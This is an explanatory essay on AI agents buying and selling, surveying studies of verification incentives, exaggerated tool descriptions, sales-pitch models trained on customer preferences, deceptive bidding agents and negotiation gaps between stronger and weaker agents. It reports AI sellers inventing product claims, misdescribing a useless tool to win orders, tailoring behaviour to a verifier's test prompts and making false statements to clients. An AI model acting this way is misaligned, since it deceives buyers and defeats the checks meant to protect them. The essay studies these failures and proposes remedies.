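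If ethics stories earn 3 points, better checking eventually pushes the firm into making a better battery. If they earn 5, it only moves the persuasion from capacity to ethics, and even a perfect check of capacity wouldn't change that. In general, let an hour of improvement be worth *a* points and need *t* hours of proof, and let an hour of uncheckable claims be worth *u* points. Better checking leads to honest effort only if

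*a*/(1 + *t*) > *u*.

So buyers have options besides checking harder. If their agents gave ethics stories half as much weight, an hour spent on them would earn the firm 2.5 points instead of 5, and the firm would go back to improving its battery. Faster testing would have the same effect, because honest work would earn more than 5 points an hour if each hour of improvement needed less than 12 minutes of testing. Staked claims would help less, because nobody could prove an ethics story false and collect the stake.

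Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, analyse choices like this one. In their model, someone divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and an evaluator sees only the results, such as exam scores. The evaluator can't encourage the right activity if the same effort would produce better-looking results elsewhere. If any reasonable scoring rule can encourage the right activity, a weighted sum of the results can too.

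One of their examples is a site that ranks restaurants by reviews and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food increases both measures. Suppose an hour in the kitchen adds 2 points to each measure, and an hour spent buying reviews adds 3 points to the review score alone. A restaurant ranked only on reviews will buy reviews, but one ranked on the sum of both measures will cook, because an hour of cooking then adds 4 points instead of 3. A buyer agent could combine laboratory results with return rates, since a better battery improves both and a dishonest seller has to fake each separately.

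The power bank firm puts all its hours into one activity because the hundredth hour earns as much as the first. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) proves a similar result, and shows that people spread their effort if each activity gets harder the more they do of it. A real firm would therefore probably do some of each activity, and better checking would change the mix gradually.

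Sellers can also manipulate the check itself. In one test in *LLM eBay*, sellers of AI models tailored their behaviour to the verifier's test prompts without becoming more useful to buyers. The market's efficiency score fell from 95.1% when they did this at a quarter of full strength to 80.6% at three-quarters and 68.9% at full strength, when they fully controlled what the verifier saw.

### Sellers that exaggerated without being asked

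*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where buyers couldn't check anything before choosing. The products were data tools, programs that an AI agent can call to fetch facts from a website. Ten real tools competed on each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram, to answer 360 questions, such as a product's bestseller rank or an account's number of followers.

The researchers first ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which questions each tool could answer. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the ten tools couldn't answer any. A buyer that picked tools at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, and one that always picked a suitable tool would have succeeded 98% of the time.

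Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description, up to 300 characters, before each of 19 rounds. The seller agent saw a real sample of its tool's output, all ten current descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. Its instructions were to get the tool selected more often, and they did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The buyers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, saw a question and the ten descriptions in random order, and had to commit to one tool. Tang and colleagues ran 20 markets, one for each combination of platform, buyer and seller model.

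In all 20, the descriptions ended up listing more kinds of data than the vendors' originals. Under all five seller models, the additions included kinds of data that the tool failed to return more than half the time. The original Amazon descriptions averaged 0.4 such false claims. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models, and to 5.6 under the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

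Some of these claims may have been honest mistakes, because one sample of output doesn't show how often a tool fails. Tang and colleagues therefore also counted claims to offer data that was missing from the seller's own sample. By the last round, Gemini's Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 such claims, while no other model's averaged more than 0.8.

| Who wrote the Amazon descriptions | Best tool's share of choices | Claude Code's success | Codex's success |
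|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 88% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 93% | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 94% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 31% | 29% |

With Gemini as the seller, buyers' success rate fell from about 89% to about 30% on Amazon, hardly better than picking at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. With the other four models as sellers, the rate never ended more than seven points below where it started, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets. These models' longer lists of data often helped buyers identify the good tools.

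Gemini's descriptions stopped being useful because they became so alike. Its sellers copied the descriptions buyers had picked most often, and in one round six tools opened with the same sentence as the tool they had copied. Buyers then picked the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time, and because the list was in random order, their choices were close to random too.

One of the Amazon tools supplied sellers' contact details and couldn't answer any of the questions. When Gemini described it accurately, no buyer chose it. From the fourth round, Gemini presented it as a tool for looking up products, and buyers chose it as many as 53 times a round. Gemini twice returned to an accurate description, and both times the orders stopped. Claude Opus 5 described the same tool as being for "SELLERS/SUPPLIERS, not products" and ended with no orders, so a vendor that cared only about orders would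 choose Gemini.

Even mild exaggeration could hurt the seller of the best tool. The best tool lost at least ten points of its share in seven of the ten combinations of platform and seller model. Under the four milder seller models, the orders it lost went almost entirely to other good tools, so buyers hardly suffered.

The experiment's design probably made the collapse worse than it would be in practice. A real agent that gets nothing back from a tool can try another one and remember the failure. Here, each session ended with the buyer's first choice, and the buyer didn't remember it on the next question. Buyers can normally judge a data tool by using it, but in this experiment its quality was as hard to judge as a credence attribute. Every seller in a market also ran on the same model, so the results don't show how one exaggerating seller would fare among restrained ones.

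### What one sentence changed

Tang and colleagues also reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer, adding a sentence that told sellers to describe only what their tool returned. With Gemini as the seller, buyers in the later rounds succeeded 94% of the time with the sentence and 41% without it. Telling sellers instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered success to 30%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller, success was 92% or 93% whatever the instructions. Each new instruction had only one run, but a difference of 53 points is hard to attribute to chance.

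Gemini could describe the tools accurately when asked, but the vendor writes the instructions, and the vendor of the contact-details tool would have lost all its orders by adding that sentence. The sentence also may not work everywhere. The AI sellers that Yang and colleagues tested kept inventing product attributes even when instructed to be honest. Those sellers had seen only some of each product's true attributes, whereas Gemini had a sample of its tool's output to compare its claims with. An instruction to be accurate probably works better when the seller agent has access to the facts.

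Tang and colleagues recommend a remedy that doesn't depend on the seller. A marketplace that runs the tools can record what each one returns, and it could show that record next to the tool's description. Sellers can't rewrite the record, and good sellers get proof of their quality for almost nothing. In the power bank example, this would raise *c* and reduce *t*. It would also be cheap, since the researchers' 600 test runs cost $8.94 in total.

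They haven't tested this remedy, and sellers would probably respond to it. Gemini's descriptions already called tools "ideal for competitor tracking", a claim that no record of returned data could contradict. A marketplace could add records of speed and breakdowns, but some vague praise would remain.

They also want developers to test models as sellers before releasing them for that job. Such a test could be quick, because in every market that collapsed, claims that went beyond the seller's own evidence were unusually common within three rewrites, and no later than the round when buyers' success first fell.

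### Sellers that learn from winning

The sellers in *Toolflation* had no memory of earlier rounds, but a merchant can train its agent on what sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, all run on GPT-4o-mini, compared two pitches for each product, explained their thinking and picked one.

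El and Zou used two methods to train a model. The first trained it on the pitches that most customers preferred, and the second also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts. They tested both methods on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to look for pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | After training |
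|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, which means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. For Llama, both increases were small compared with the variation between repeated measurements of the untrained model. The rise in deceptive marketing was clearer for Qwen, whose sales barely increased.

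El and Zou found stronger evidence in a second version, where they described the simulated customers by age, income and similar facts. After training on pitches and thoughts, Llama won 57.1% of contests, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. In one example from the main experiment, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone. People also preferred the trained model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

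These results fit those from haggling agents, which became less honest when trained for profit, even though nobody rewarded deception. El and Zou also tried to train a commercial model through OpenAI's service. The service rejected their election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell.

An agent can also learn by rewriting its own instructions, without any change to the model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI bidders competed for a client's job in 50 scenarios. In one, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. The client, run on GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said, while an auditor compared their statements with the truth.

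Even when their instructions didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of sessions. After a bidder reflected on one session and revised its strategy, the range was 90% to 98%. The share of the bidder's turns that contained a false statement rose for every model. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

Those win rates should be treated with caution. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but the rates reported before the revisions never total more than 16%. In sessions with only one turn, the share of sessions with a false statement should also equal the share of turns with one, but the paper reports 88% and 52% for Qwen. It explains neither discrepancy, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

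Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new jobs better than honesty does. With two of the three models tested, agents encouraged to deceive won every contest in nine new scenarios, while a Qwen agent told not to lie won 67%. But the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from the Gemini and Kimi agents told not to lie, compared with about 3.7 from agents with no guidance. Since even the agents told not to lie were dishonest, the comparison shows little about how honest bidders would fare.

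Even in longer contests, where the bidders could question each other, the first bidder made a false statement in at least 80% of sessions. The rival couldn't see the first bidder's private details, so it had no evidence to offer the client. The simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment couldn't check anything either. Both experiments show how competition affects persuasion when *c* is zero, but not how sellers would adapt to buyers that check.

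### What a weaker agent costs its owner

If agents on both sides keep improving, people with weaker agents may fall behind. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval, and people then exchanged the goods.

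Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, and didn't tell people until the end which of the four counted or how they differed. In two of the copies, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while in another copy a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

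People didn't seem to notice a difference between the deals Opus and Haiku made for them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and strangers trading for profit might exploit a weak agent more.

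In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer knew only the retail price and its own budget. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. Compared with these pairings, buyers with weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. Property probably dominates these averages because it costs much more than the other goods.

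The models in that study are now old, but its co-author Jiaxin Pei told Stanford HAI in *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that he wouldn't trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase. Most online shops don't haggle, as Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* points out, so for now these gaps matter mainly on sites such as eBay and Facebook Marketplace.

Both experiments measured prices, not whether the agents told the truth. Anthropic noticed one agent inventing personal details, including a move to a new home, but didn't count false claims. For many purchases, whether the claims are true matters more than the haggling. Paying 2% extra for an £8,500 car costs £170, while wrongly believing that a damaged car is accident-free costs £3,500. If a weaker agent fell for one more such lie in every 20 or so purchases, its owner would lose as much as by overpaying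 2% on all of them.

Weaker overseers tend to catch fewer of a stronger model's tricks, but a search of an insurer's database returns the same result whichever model requests it. Fixed checks like this could therefore protect people with cheap agents almost as well as people with expensive ones, provided the agents run the checks and act on the results.

### Does the race end?

Sellers can adapt quickly. Gemini's descriptions got worse within three rewrites, and the bidders in *Evolving Deception* changed their tactics after a single session. Each new check gives sellers a reason to look for a claim it doesn't cover. Merchants also choose which model sells for them, and they can lose orders by choosing a restrained one. This suggests that checking and persuasion could keep escalating indefinitely.

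But a race can also stop without anyone becoming honest. Once all ten descriptions in a Gemini market looked much the same, a seller gained little by copying the others more closely. The market had settled into babbling, meaning that buyers could learn nothing from the descriptions. That outcome may be stable, but it hurts good sellers. The best Amazon tool's share had fallen from 63% to 11%, so its vendor would have had a strong reason to pay for proof or to ask the marketplace to publish its records.

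Easier checking can reduce exaggeration in a real market. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2012) found that ski resorts reported substantially more fresh snow at weekends, when more people could come. Visits to the resorts' websites suggested that skiers already discounted those reports, yet the resorts kept exaggerating. Exaggeration fell sharply after a new feature in an iPhone app made it easier for skiers to share conditions from the slopes. The drop was larger at resorts with better iPhone reception.

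The abstract of the published version (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) no longer mentions the app, so that result deserves some caution. It does report that resorts without money-back guarantees exaggerated more. The study also can't show where the resorts' effort went. They couldn't improve natural snowfall, and they may have started boasting about their restaurants instead.

Another reason for hope is that four of the five models in *Toolflation* mostly kept to their own evidence, even though exaggerating could have been to their advantage. Relying on this would be risky, because incentives alone don't predict how a model will behave. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in an auction whose rules make honest bidding the best strategy. One behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, and the other hardly did at all. A merchant can also train a model to exaggerate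 more, or switch to one that already does.

Sellers will most likely become more honest about facts that are easy to check and keep exaggerating about the rest. How much buyers benefit then depends on how their agents treat claims that are hard to check. The operator of a buyer's agent can watch for this shift by comparing listings from before and after the agent starts a new check. If power bank listings stop inflating capacity but add hard-to-check claims about ethical mines, the agent should give those claims less weight. Otherwise, sellers will just be exaggerating about mines instead of capacity.
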